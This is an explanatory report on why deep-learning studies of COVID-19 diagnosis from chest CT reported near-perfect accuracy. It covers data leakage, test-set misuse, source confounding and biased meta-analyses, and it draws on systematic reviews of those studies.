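# Overstated accuracy in deep-learning studies of CT diagnosis: how it arises, how to detect it and how to prevent it

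## CT scans, deep learning and the near-perfect results of 2020

Computed tomography (CT) uses X-rays to produce cross-sectional images of the body. Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that trains a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, on labelled examples instead of having a programmer write the rules. In 2020 many research groups trained networks to tell from a chest CT whether a patient had COVID-19, and several reported accuracy above 99%. Most of the near-perfect figures later proved unreliable, and systematic reviewers found none of the models they examined fit for clinical use. The problems lay more in how researchers gathered the images, divided them and counted the results than in the networks.

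### What a CT scan records

An ordinary chest X-ray is one flat picture in which the front and back of the chest overlap. A CT scanner instead takes many cross-sections, called slices, which together form a stack called a volume. The scans that Ko, Chung and colleagues (2020) collected for *COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using a Simple 2D Deep Learning Framework* had between 51 and 1,094 slices each. The slices were 0.5 to 3 millimetres thick and measured 512 by 512 pixels.

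Each pixel holds a number on the Hounsfield scale, which measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. Air is −1,000, water is 0 and bone is well above 0. A screen cannot usefully show the full range at once, so radiologists choose a range to display, called a window. Ko and colleagues used a lung window centred on −600 and 1,500 units wide, which keeps the values from −1,350 to +150 and turns anything denser white. They then saved the slices as greyscale images and shrank them to 256 by 256 pixels. After these steps, the network's input contained much less information than the scanner had recorded.

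COVID-19 pneumonia leaves a fairly characteristic pattern. In *Application of deep learning technique to manage COVID-19 in routine clinical practice*, Ardakani, Kanafi and colleagues (2020) list the main signs, which appear mostly near the outer edge of the lungs: ground-glass opacity (a hazy patch through which blood vessels still show), patchy consolidation (areas where fluid has replaced the air and hides the vessels) and "crazy paving" (haze crossed by a mesh of thickened lines). These signs change quickly. In one Chinese series described in *Radiological approaches to COVID-19 pneumonia*, a patch in one lung became diffuse haze in both, with consolidation, within one to three weeks.

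Diagnosing from the images alone is difficult because other infections can look much the same. Ground-glass opacity is also common in influenza, SARS and MERS.

### Why doctors considered CT

The usual laboratory test for COVID-19 is RT-PCR, which detects the virus's genetic material in a swab. In early 2020 some hospitals did not have enough kits, and China's National Health Commission encouraged doctors to diagnose from symptoms and CT findings, according to *Can chest CT improve sensitivity of COVID-19 diagnosis in comparison to PCR?*. The test also missed infections. *Role of Chest Computed Tomography* summarises a series of 51 patients in which the first swab was positive in only 36. A second test found 12 more, and the last three patients needed a third or fourth. CT was abnormal in 98% of the group, but all 51 had the disease, so the series can't be used to estimate how often CT gives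 false alarms.

Hubei, the province around Wuhan, went furthest by letting doctors count a patient as a case on clinical and CT grounds. On 13 February 2020 the authorities reported 14,840 new cases, of which 13,332 were clinical diagnoses. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2020) report these figures in *Deep learning-based model for detecting 2019 novel coronavirus pneumonia* and add that the province's cities had fewer than 4,500 radiologists. Early lesions are small, so the radiologists usually needed slices of 2.5 millimetres or less instead of the conventional 5, which meant more images per patient. This workload was the practical case for automation, since a manual reading could take up to 15 minutes and a computer's a few seconds, according to Pham (2020) in *A comprehensive study on classification of COVID-19 on computed tomography*.

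The accuracy of CT itself depends on its sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of patients without the disease it clears. *The sensitivity and specificity of chest CT in the diagnosis of COVID-19* discusses a series of 1,014 patients from Wuhan, in which radiologists called the CT positive in 97% of patients with a positive RT-PCR result and 75% of those with a negative one. Measured against RT-PCR, CT therefore had a sensitivity of 97% but a specificity of only 25%. Some of the apparent false positives were probably infections that the swab had missed, and others were probably different lung diseases, but the figures do not separate the two. *A meta-analysis of accuracy and sensitivity of chest CT and RT-PCR* reports a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 46% across 60 studies and 5,744 patients.

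Professional associations in the United States and the United Kingdom advised against using CT for screening or routine diagnosis of COVID-19, partly because influenza pneumonia can look similar to COVID-19 pneumonia, as Harmon, Sanford and colleagues (2020) note in *Artificial intelligence for the detection of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest CT*. Laboratory tests have since become widely available and now settle the diagnosis in most cases. *Performance of AI Approaches for COVID-19 Diagnosis Using Chest CT Scans* describes CT as still useful when tests are scarce, when doctors suspect a false negative, and for judging the stage of the disease.

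### How researchers build an image classifier

Nearly all the CT models of 2020 were convolutional neural networks. Such a network processes the grid of pixel values in layers. In the first layer a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image. At each position the program multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. For a filter w, a constant b and an image x, the output at position (i, j) is

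max(0, b + Σ w(m, n) · x(i + m, j + n)),

where the sum runs over the cells of the filter. One filter gives high values along a vertical edge, another over a speckled texture. Pooling layers shrink the resulting maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Later filters work on the output of earlier ones and so pick out larger and more complicated shapes.

The last layers turn these features into a diagnosis. The network built by Ko and colleagues produced three scores, one each for COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. A function called softmax then converted the scores into probabilities that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

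Training sets the network's weights. For each labelled image, the program computes a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. The penalty is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. An optimiser then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over many small batches of images. The procedure isn't specific to lungs or viruses, so the network can learn any regularity in the pixels that lowers the penalty, whether it is a lesion or a quirk of one hospital's scanner.

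**Transfer learning.** Pham had 746 CT images, far too few to train a network such as DenseNet-201, with its 20 million weights, from scratch. Most groups therefore began with a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories such as keyboards, pencils and animals. The early filters of such a network detect edges and textures, which are useful for CT as well. Pham replaced the final layer of each network he tested with a new one that had two outputs (COVID-19 or not), then trained the network for six passes through the CT images. Other groups freeze some of the old weights and adjust only the rest, a variant that *Radiologists versus Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes. Researchers also enlarge small training sets by augmentation. Ko and colleagues made ten slightly rotated or zoomed versions of each training image, which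 brought their training set to 31,940 images but added no new patients.

A model can take a CT scan one slice at a time or as a whole volume. Ko and colleagues classified single slices. Ardakani and colleagues used only part of a slice. A radiologist drew a rectangle around the infected region, and the network received that patch at 60 by 60 pixels. Harmon and colleagues built a volume-based model, which rescaled the whole lung region to a block of 192 by 192 by 64 points and gave one answer per scan.

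In *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence system for COVID-19 diagnosis*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2020) chose a slice-based network because volumes need much more computer memory than slices, and because slice results show where in the lung the infection lies. A doctor needs an answer about the whole patient, so a slice-based system also needs a rule for combining slices. Jin and colleagues added a separate module for this. Chen and colleagues counted a patient as positive only if three consecutive slices showed a lesion in the same quarter of the image.

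A network with millions of weights can fit a few hundred images perfectly and still fail on the next one, so its score on its training images is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Researchers therefore divide their data into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to make choices such as which network to use and when to stop training. They should use the test set only once, at the end, to measure the finished model. Ko and colleagues held back 20% of their images as a test set and used the other 80% to decide when to stop training. But they compared their four candidate networks on the test set and reported the best one's score as their main result. Ardakani and colleagues had only training and validation sets, and their main result is the best validation score among ten networks. Papers use these terms differently, so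 readers have to check how each "validation" result was produced.

### Sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and AUC

All the common measures start from a count of right and wrong answers. Li, Qin and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect COVID-19 and Community-acquired Pneumonia*, published theirs for an independent test set of 434 scans:

| | Scans with COVID-19 | Scans without COVID-19 |
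|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 114 (true positives) | 13 (false positives) |
| Model negative | 13 (false negatives) | 294 (true negatives) |
| Total | 127 | 307 |

Sensitivity is 114 out of 127, or 90%. Specificity is 294 out of 307, or 96%. Accuracy is the share of all scans classified correctly, here 408 out of 434, or 94%. Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of cases. A model that called all of these scans negative would be 71% accurate but would detect none of the 127 positive ones.

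These three figures also depend on the operating threshold, the score above which the output counts as a positive diagnosis. When Harmon and colleagues lowered the threshold of one of their models from 0.5 to 0.376, sensitivity rose from 75% to about 85%, while specificity fell from 95.1% to 92.8%. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at each threshold, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random non-diseased one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Li and colleagues reported 0.96, so a random scan with COVID-19 would score higher than a random scan without it about 96% of the time.

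### The headline results

The table lists seven papers from 2020 in order of the number of patients, with figures from the original publications.

| Study | Images or scans | Patients | Headline result | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 46,096 images | 106 | 98.85% accuracy per image, 95.24% per patient | – |
| Ardakani and colleagues | 1,020 image patches | 194 | 99.51% accuracy | 0.994 |
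| Pham | 746 images | 216 with COVID-19, plus controls | 96.20% accuracy | 0.98 |
| Ko and colleagues | 3,993 images | 306 | 99.87% accuracy | 1.00 |
| Harmon and colleagues | 2,724 scans | 2,617 | 90.8% accuracy | 0.949 |
| Li and colleagues | 4,352 scans | 3,322 | 90% sensitivity, 96% specificity | 0.96 |
| Jin and colleagues | 11,356 scans | 9,025 | 91.5% accuracy over four classes | 0.978 |

Reviews often copy such figures wrongly, so the originals are worth checking. *COVID-19 Detection on Chest X-ray and CT Scan* (Costa, Silva and colleagues, 2022) places the papers by Ardakani and by Chen among the 25 most cited in the field. It gives 99.63% for Ardakani's paper, which is the accuracy on the training data. It presents Chen's 98.85% as the result at an outside hospital, but that figure came from the hospital that supplied the training images. *Resetting the baseline* (Altaf, Islam and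 Akhtar, 2021) credits one of Ardakani's networks with 100% accuracy, while the original paper reports 99.02%.

Altaf and colleagues nevertheless noticed that these results were the opposite of what one would expect. More data should make a better model, yet plain transfer learning on a few hundred or a few thousand images often beat both more elaborate methods and models with far more data. Pham reported higher accuracy with 746 images than Harmon or Jin did with thousands of scans, although Altaf and colleagues could not reproduce Pham's 96% when they divided the same images differently. Ko's best network made one mistake about COVID-19 in 799 test images, whereas Harmon's made about 123 in 1,337 patients.

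Part of the gap has a legitimate explanation, because the tasks differed. Jin's model had to choose between four diagnoses, which is harder than choosing between two, and classifying a whole scan is a different task from classifying one slice. Also, not every small study did well. *A Deep Learning Based Approach for Patient Pulmonary CT Image Screening* reports 79.39% on 548 images from 44 people. Some larger studies reported fairly high results. *Assisting scalable diagnosis automatically via CT images in the combat against COVID-19* describes a volume-based model, developed on 1,993 patients, that reached 94.3% on 522 others.

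The rest is harder to excuse. One clue in the papers is the number of patients behind the images. Of Ko's 1,194 COVID-19 images, 1,094 came from 20 patients, about 55 each, and neighbouring slices of the same lung are nearly identical. Chen's collection has the most images in the table but the fewest patients. Its test set held 42 people, so the per-patient accuracy of 95.24% means the model classified 40 correctly and two incorrectly.

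Ardakani's comparison of the networks with a radiologist gives another clue. The radiologist scored 86.27% on whole slices but only 60.29% on small patches, not far above guessing, while the best network scored 99.51% on patches of the same kind. Ardakani and colleagues explain that a radiologist needs to see the surrounding lung, whereas a computer can measure fine patterns that the eye misses. That may be right, but we would expect the same gap if the patches from the two groups differed in some way unrelated to the disease, and we cannot tell from an accuracy figure which explanation is correct.

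To tell them apart, a reader has to go through the study in the order it was put together, starting with where the images came from. The patients and the test that settled their diagnosis come next, followed by the split between training and test data. The reader can then look at the metrics, the threshold and the sample size, then at results from other hospitals, and then at prospective use in the clinic. The quality of the written report and the availability of code and data come last.

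## What systematic reviews found in the published studies

In a systematic review, researchers gather the studies on one question through a search planned in advance and assess each study by the same written criteria. Several groups reviewed the COVID-19 imaging models this way while new papers were still appearing. Reviewers who examined the methods concluded that no model was fit for clinical use, but others averaged the reported results and concluded that deep learning diagnosed COVID-19 very well. Their sets of papers overlapped, so they disagreed mainly about how far to trust the accuracy reported in a flawed study.

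### From 2,212 records to 62 papers

A team of clinicians and algorithm developers published the most detailed of these reviews in 2021. The team registered its methods and then searched for every journal article and preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described a new machine-learning model for COVID-19 based on chest X-rays or CT. Some models were for diagnosis and others for prognosis (predicting how ill a patient will become). Two people independently assessed each paper at every stage.

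| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 2,212 |
| After removing duplicates | 2,150 |
| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
| Relevant full text | 320 |
| Adequately documented methods | 62 |

The last step assessed only documentation and removed four in five papers. For deep-learning papers, the team used CLAIM, a reporting checklist for medical-imaging AI, and chose eight items as the minimum another group would need to repeat the work. The team excluded any paper that missed at least one of the eight. Of 254 deep-learning papers, 215 failed, and 110 of those missed three or more items.

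The most common omission, in 132 papers, was how the researchers had selected their final model. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the researchers picked the network with the best test score, as Ko and colleagues did. In addition, 125 papers did not adequately explain how the researchers had prepared the images, and 105 left out training details.

The team assessed papers without deep learning using a different standard, the Radiomics Quality Score. These papers used simpler statistical models based on measured image features, such as texture. Passing required only 6 of 36 points, and 44 of the 69 papers failed. The team acknowledges that CLAIM was stricter, so the two failure rates do not show which kind of research was better documented.

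This screen is also the review's main limitation, because the verdict on clinical use covers only the 62 papers that passed it. The team did not assess the other 258 in detail, and states that exclusion was not a judgement on a model's quality. Papers from *Radiology*, *Cell* and *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging* failed the screen. So did papers that gave the missing details in their public code, because the team judged only the text, and preprints that may have been improved later. There is no obvious reason to expect that papers describing their methods less fully used sounder ones, but the team did not test this.

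### What was wrong with the 62

Thirty-seven of the remaining papers used deep learning, 23 used older methods and two used both. Eighteen applied deep learning to diagnosis from CT, with AUCs from 0.70 to 1.00. Only seven of the CT papers used whole volumes, and the others used separate slices or patches.

The team rated all 62 papers with PROBAST, a tool for judging risk of bias in studies of prediction models. It has separate ratings for the participants, the predictors (the information that goes into the model), the outcome (here mostly how the researchers decided who had COVID-19) and the analysis. Fifty-five papers had a high risk of bias in at least one of these areas, and the other seven had an unclear risk in at least one.

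Participants were the weakest area, with 45 papers at high risk, 11 unclear and only six at low risk. Many papers used public image collections that anyone could contribute to, and some compared adults who had COVID-19 with children who did not. Only ten papers had a low-risk analysis, mostly because the others had few COVID-19 cases, relied on a single held-out test set or evaluated the results too narrowly. The outcome ratings were better, with 25 papers at low risk, 26 unclear and 11 at high risk. In 38 papers the team could not rate the predictors, because a deep network builds its own features, which are hard to identify.

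Some of these ratings depended on thresholds the team had to choose. A common rule for conventional models requires at least 20 diseased patients per predictor, which makes little sense for a network with millions of weights. The team instead rated studies with fewer than 500 COVID-19 images as high risk for sample size and those with more than 2,000 as low risk. Other reviewers could reasonably have chosen different thresholds. The team's may even have been lenient, because they counted images rather than patients, so a study with just over 2,000 slices from 40 patients would have been rated low risk.

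Other findings involved less judgement:

- **External testing.** Forty-eight of the 62 papers tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an external test, but in one of them the supposedly separate collection already contained the training images.
- **Uncertainty.** Of the 37 deep-learning papers, 23 gave no confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Thirty did not check whether the result held up when conditions changed.
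- **Patients.** Twenty-six of the 37 did not report the age, sex or similar characteristics of the patients in each part of the data.
- **Code.** Thirteen of the 62 papers came with published code, and only seven of those included the trained weights, which another hospital would need to run the same model.

The team found no paper that combined a description detailed enough to reproduce the model, good development practice and enough external testing to justify wider use. It concluded that none of the models, as reported, was a likely candidate for clinical use.

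A high risk-of-bias rating, which is based on a study's design, means that the reported accuracy is probably too high. The rating doesn't estimate by how much, and the reported accuracy can still turn out to be right. Only a new test on suitable patients can show whether it is right for a given model.

### The living review

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) covered a wider range of models, including those based on symptoms and blood tests. It was a living review, meaning one that is updated as new studies appear. The first version, in April 2020, covered 31 models. The third update, in January 2021, covered 232 models from 169 studies found in a search up to 1 July 2020.

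Seventy-five of the 232 models diagnosed COVID-19 from images, mostly CT scans or X-rays, and their reported AUCs ranged from 0.70 to more than 0.99. Wynants and colleagues also used PROBAST, and rated 226 of the 232 models at high risk of bias and the other six at unclear risk.

The main problem with the image models was again the choice of patients. Of the 75 models, 55 used data collected in an unsuitable or unclear way, for instance by gathering patients with and without the disease separately. For 39 models, Wynants and colleagues could not tell whether the patients without COVID-19 had ever been suspected of having it. A diagnostic test is meant for people suspected of having the disease, and healthy volunteers are much easier to tell apart from pneumonia patients. Only one of the 75 models had a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies.

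Testing a model on outside data did not guarantee a reliable estimate of its accuracy. Across all types of model, Wynants and colleagues assessed 70 such tests and rated 67 at high risk of bias and three at unclear risk. An earlier update of their review listed, for example, a CT model by Gozes and colleagues. Its developers used scans from 50 patients and reported an AUC of 0.996 on outside data, but the infected patients in that test came from China and the controls from the United States. A network could do well on such a test by recognising differences between the two countries' scanners. The model by Li and colleagues was also rated at high risk of bias, despite the study's large sample.

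The 2021 team excluded poorly documented papers before rating the rest, while Wynants and colleagues kept them in. Nearly every paper rated failed under both approaches, so the strict CLAIM screen alone can't explain the poor ratings. But the reviews covered overlapping papers and used the same tool, so they are not two independent confirmations.

Wynants and colleagues finished the review in July 2022 with a fourth update that lists 731 models and validations. Its risk-of-bias counts don't apply to CT diagnosis, because the group had stopped assessing diagnostic models once laboratory tests were widely available. All 545 entries rated at high risk of bias are among the 606 prognostic ones. The group last assessed models for image-based diagnosis in January 2021.

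Unlike the earlier versions, the final version includes 29 entries at low risk of bias, which give some idea of what careful studies report. Their measure is the C index, which equals the AUC when the outcome is simply yes or no. Low-risk studies that developed a new model reported values from 0.77 to 0.93, and low-risk external tests reported 0.56 to 0.78. The highest value reported for any model for patients with COVID-19 was a perfect 1. These figures do not carry over to CT diagnosis, because predicting who will die or deteriorate is a different task from recognising a disease on a scan. The low-risk external tests also all came from one study of 411 patients at a single British centre. However, the best diagnostic model in the January 2021 update also fell short of a perfect score, with an AUC of 0.84 in an external test. Jehi and colleagues had developed this model, a statistical formula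 rather than an image classifier, on 11,672 people with suspected COVID-19.

### The quality of the reviews themselves

Reviewers can be careless too. Jemioło, Storman and Orzechowski (2022) conducted an umbrella review, or review of reviews, titled *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19 Detection in Medical Imaging*. They searched nine databases up to 1 September 2020 and found 22 reviews of AI models that diagnosed COVID-19 from images. Together, these reviews discussed 165 original studies.

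Jemioło and colleagues rated all 22 reviews "critically low" in quality, the bottom grade of the AMSTAR 2 tool. A review received this grade if it had flaws in more than one of seven critical items. None of the reviews listed the papers it had excluded or explained which study designs were eligible, and 21 had major flaws in reporting.

On average, the 22 reviews covered only 14% of the original studies already available when they were submitted or published. Twelve did not mention any earlier review, and 14% of the 22 discussed only studies that earlier reviews had already covered. Reviewers who described the same study sometimes disagreed about basic facts, such as its accuracy or the network it used.

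The rating is harsh partly because Jemioło and colleagues accepted any paper that called itself a review or survey, systematic or not, while AMSTAR 2 is a tool for systematic reviews. An informal survey of network designs was bound to fail. The rating also cannot cover the final versions of the two large reviews described above, because all 22 papers appeared between April and October 2020. It doesn't cover the meta-analyses either, because none of the 22 combined results statistically.

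### Meta-analyses that reported excellent performance

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate, usually an average that gives more weight to the more precise studies. *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Screening COVID-19 Patients Using Digital Images* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 peer-reviewed studies published by 25 April 2020, eight on CT and eight on X-rays. The pooled sensitivity was 95%, the specificity 96% and the AUC 0.98. For the CT studies alone, they were 94%, 95% and 0.96. Poly and colleagues concluded that deep learning had "immense potential" for identifying COVID-19 patients and could help radiologists diagnose them correctly and quickly.

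There is a reasonable case for taking such figures seriously. Each study is small and imprecise, but different research groups used different networks on both X-rays and CT, and most reported a sensitivity above 90%. In three of the studies, radiologists also read images and did worse than the networks. When junior radiologists could see the network's output, their sensitivity rose by 8 to 15 percentage points and their specificity by 5.

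Montazeri, ZahediNasab and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Models for Image-Based Diagnosis and Prognosis of COVID-19*, reviewed 44 studies, 28 of them on CT, without pooling the results. In their conclusion, they called the models' ability to separate patients with and without the disease "excellent", but warned that the studies were at high risk of bias and advised against using any of the models in practice. These statements are compatible if "excellent" describes the reported figures and the warning concerns whether those figures are reliable.

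The ratings in these reviews need careful reading because they depend on who makes them and which tool they use. Montazeri and colleagues write that all 44 studies were at high risk of bias, but their own table marks three as unclear. One of the three appears to be the study by Ardakani and colleagues, since the ten networks listed for it match. Poly and colleagues included that study and rated its patient selection and reference standard at high risk of bias, but they used a different tool, QUADAS-2, which is designed for studies of diagnostic tests.

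Poly and colleagues rated all 16 of their studies high-risk for the reference standard. They also rated all 16 high-risk for patient selection in their table, but described that area as unclear in the text. They pooled the results anyway, so it is hard to say what the average means.

### Why averaging does not remove a shared bias

Suppose the true sensitivity of these models among the patients for whom they are intended is θ. Study number i reports a value yᵢ that differs from θ for two reasons:

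yᵢ = θ + bᵢ + eᵢ

Here eᵢ is chance error, which arises because the study tested a limited number of patients. The other term, bᵢ, is bias, the amount by which the study's design pushes the result up or down regardless of how many patients it has. The average over k studies is then

average of y = θ + average of b + average of e.

Chance errors tend to cancel when studies are averaged. If each of k studies has a standard error of σ and the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is σ/√k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. Biases cancel only if about as many studies understate the accuracy as overstate it. Most of the faults that reviewers found in the COVID-19 papers, such as easy control patients, repeated images and choosing the best network on the test data, raise the reported accuracy. Adding more studies with these faults therefore does not reduce the average bias.

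Pooling studies that share a bias can make a wrong estimate look more certain. In a made-up example, the true sensitivity is 75% and every study overstates it by 10 percentage points. A single study with a standard error of 6 points would typically report 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 97%, which includes the true value. Pooling 16 such studies reduces the standard error to 1.5 points. The estimate is still 85%, but the interval now runs from 82% to 88% and excludes the true value.

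Standard refinements to meta-analysis don't correct a bias that all the studies share. A random-effects model, which Poly and colleagues used for part of their analysis, allows the studies to have different true values and widens the confidence interval to reflect this. The widening depends on differences between the studies, so a shared bias doesn't affect it. Analysts can also compare the results of studies at low and high risk of bias, but Poly and colleagues had no low-risk studies.

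Wynants and colleagues noted that some hospitals supplied scans to several studies and that other studies drew on the same public collections, often without stating which version. Studies that share patients also share some of their chance errors. If the errors of every pair of studies have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error in the example above is 3.5 points instead of 1.5. An analyst who assumes independence will report an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

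The intervals in the meta-analysis by Poly and colleagues look too narrow for a related reason. The pooled sensitivity has an interval of 94% to 95%, although individual results ranged from 79% to 100%. The 16 studies included 5,896 COVID-19 images, and an interval that narrow is roughly what one would get from 5,896 separate patients from a single population. But many of those images were slices from the same people, and the studies came from different places. One CT study contributed 95% of the images in the whole analysis (617,775 of 651,721), so the total number of images is a poor guide to how broad the evidence is.

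Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of corona virus disease 2019 chest computer tomography image recognition*, later pooled 32 articles on CT alone. The data covered 51,392 patients with confirmed COVID-19 and 7,686 uninfected people, a ratio of nearly seven to one. Few clinics would see such a mix, which suggests that many of the original researchers started from confirmed cases and looked for controls afterwards. The ratio itself does not directly affect sensitivity or specificity.

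A meta-analysis of biased studies can still show what researchers have reported, and the spread of their results can be more informative than the average. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 99.51% in the eight CT studies that Poly and colleagues pooled. A doctor at a hospital outside those studies has no reason to expect accuracy near the middle of that range, and an analyst can look for what the lower-scoring studies did differently.

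*Diagnostic value of chest computed tomography imaging for COVID-19*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies with 9,004 patients, found that chest CT had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 71%. In the pooled results for deep-learning models, sensitivity was similar, at 94%, but specificity was 95%, which means 5 false alarms per 100 uninfected people instead of 29. The networks may be better at separating COVID-19 from other lung diseases, but the same gap would appear if researchers had tested them on easier control patients. Wynants and colleagues could not establish who the controls were for more than half of the image models.

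Comparisons within a study are more robust. If a radiologist and a network read the same scans, and the choice of patients inflates both scores by the same amount b, the bias cancels in the difference between them: (θ₁ + b) − (θ₂ + b) = θ₁ − θ₂. The improvement among junior radiologists therefore deserves more weight than the pooled 95%. The bias does not cancel if it inflates only the network's score, as it would if the network had learned to recognise the scanner, which a radiologist would ignore.

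### Whether the pandemic was exceptional

Deep-learning studies of medical imaging already combined high average accuracy with weak designs before COVID-19. This suggests that the faults in the 2020 studies were not a product of the emergency, when researchers worked fast, with little data and under pressure to publish. Jemioło and colleagues cite a review from before the wave of COVID-19 papers in which 58 of 81 deep-learning studies of medical imaging were at high risk of bias. They also cite a pre-pandemic meta-analysis of 82 studies, in which deep learning had a pooled sensitivity of 87%, against 86% for health professionals, and a specificity of 93%, against 91%.

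*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies published between January 2014 and February 2024. Seventeen used CT, for cancers of the lung, pancreas, oesophagus, colon and other organs. In every study, several radiologists or other doctors read the same images with and without help from AI. This design tests whether AI improves a doctor's reading, which is closer to how hospitals would use AI than a comparison of AI with doctors.

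Twenty-three of the studies had enough data to pool. With AI, the readers' sensitivity rose from 67% to 79% and their specificity from 82% to 87%. These gains are much more modest than the COVID-19 results, and they are also more believable because the readers assessed the same cases with and without AI. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless had concerns about bias in 17 of the 34 studies.

A reader who sees a scan twice may remember it, so most researchers left a gap of one week to six months between the two readings. In four studies there was no gap, and the readers revised their first answer after seeing the AI's. Four others did not report any precaution. The reference standard also varied. Some researchers relied on tissue samples, while in many studies of lung nodules (small round spots that may be early cancer) a panel of senior radiologists decided what the image showed.

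The mix of cases was often artificial too. In a CT study of lung nodules by Chao and colleagues, readers saw 100 scans with nodules and 100 normal ones. In a CT study of oesophageal cancer by Yasaka and colleagues, 25 of the 50 patients had the disease. Cancer is far rarer in most CT departments, and a doctor who expects it in half of patients may read scans differently from one who expects it in 1%.

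The table puts the risk-of-bias counts side by side.

| Review | What the reviewers assessed | High risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Older review cited by Jemioło and colleagues | 81 studies of deep learning in medical imaging | 58 (72%) |
| Montazeri and colleagues | 44 studies of COVID-19 imaging | 41 (93%) |
| Wynants and colleagues, January 2021 | 232 COVID-19 models of all kinds | 226 (97%) |
| Team of clinicians and developers, 2021 | 62 papers on COVID-19 imaging | 55 (89%) |
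| Zhao and colleagues | 34 studies of cancer imaging with AI assistance | 17 (50%), counted as "concern of bias" |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the reviewers used different tools and thresholds. The COVID-19 literature does look worse than the rest, plausibly because the studies were rushed. The lower figure for cancer may partly reflect which studies Zhao and colleagues accepted. A group that recruits several radiologists to read every case twice has already put more work into evaluation than one that trains a network on a public dataset. Their review excluded studies without such readers, and most COVID-19 studies had none.

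## Checking where the images came from

Patient selection was the weakest part of most studies the reviewers rated, often because of where the images came from. Researchers without access to a hospital archive took scans of COVID-19 patients from one source and comparison scans from another. A network trained on such a mixture can reach high accuracy by telling the two sources apart, even if it has learned nothing about the disease.

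### How recognising the source produces a high score

A shortcut is an image feature that predicts the label in a dataset but has nothing to do with the disease. Shortcuts can come from scan settings, marks left by a particular scanner, differences in age or sex between the groups, and a hospital's working habits, according to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026).

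Suppose that a share p of the COVID-19 images and a share q of the other images come from hospital A, and the rest come from hospital B. A network that recognises hospital A perfectly, and calls all its images positive, will have

sensitivity = p and specificity = 1 − q.

Suppose a network labels every image from hospital A as COVID-19 and every image from hospital B as negative. If 90% of the COVID-19 images and 20% of the other images come from A, the network reaches 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity without using any information about the lungs. If every COVID-19 image comes from A and every other image from B, both figures are 100%. The same rule is useless at a third hospital. If that hospital's scans resemble those from A, the network will call every patient positive.

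The Allen School (2021), the computer science department of the University of Washington, uses the term "worst-case confounding" when all the COVID-19 images come from source A and all the negative images come from source B. Statistical corrections for a weaker association between source and diagnosis do not work here, because they need some COVID-19 images from B or some negative images from A for comparison.

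Holding back part of the collection as a test set doesn't reveal the problem either, because the link between source and label is just as strong in the held-back images. A reader therefore has to find out where the images in each class came from, whatever the test score.

### How a source leaves its mark on the images

In the COVID-CT dataset, an early public collection, the images with and without COVID-19 came from different sources. Yang, He and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-CT-Dataset*, searched 760 preprints posted between 19 January and 25 March 2020 and extracted 349 CT images of 216 COVID-19 patients. They took the images without COVID-19 from an online database of teaching cases (MedPix), a set of lung cancer scans (LUNA), a radiology website (Radiopaedia) and journal articles in the PubMed Central archive. Any feature typical of figures in early-2020 preprints was therefore associated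 with COVID-19 in the dataset.

Critics told Yang and colleagues that a picture in an article is a poor substitute for a scan. It lacks the scan's Hounsfield values, has fewer shades of grey and often a lower resolution, and shows only the slices that the article's writers chose. Yang and colleagues put this to a senior radiologist in Wuhan, who replied that an experienced doctor can make the diagnosis even from a smartphone photograph of a scan. That may well be true of doctors, but it does not address the risk that a network will learn to tell a preprint figure from a lung cancer scan.

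Yang and colleagues tested on original scans instead of pictures from articles. All 173 positive test images came from four patients in one collection, and 164 of the 168 negative ones came from LUNA, which had also supplied some of the negative training images. Yang and colleagues compared two sets of 118 positive training images. A DenseNet-169 network reached 69.8% accuracy with positive images from the collection that supplied the positive test cases, and 57.8% with positive images from articles. They concluded that an original scan is more useful for training than a picture from an article, but the same gap would appear if the network had partly learned the look of that collection.

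Published cases are also a skewed sample of patients, because doctors tend to publish the unusual and severe ones (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, the preprint of the review that screened 2,212 records). A collection of such cases is likely to contain too little early disease, for which a model is most useful.

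Compression and cropping are harder to notice. Hospitals store scans in DICOM format, which keeps the full range of image values and records the scanner and its settings. Public collections often hold JPEG or PNG copies instead, which lose some of this information. Roberts and colleagues warn that the lost detail matters most when one class of images has lost more than the other, and that without the DICOM record nobody can check whether a model's output depends on the scanner.

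Cropping can do the same. The positive images in COVID-CT are between 153 and 1,853 pixels high, but a network needs inputs of one fixed size. Resizing blurs the small images, discards detail from the large ones and stretches any that are not square. If the two classes differ in their original sizes, the amount of blur predicts the label. If the small patches that Ardakani and colleagues used were typically larger in one group than in the other before resizing, a network could have separated the groups by blur.

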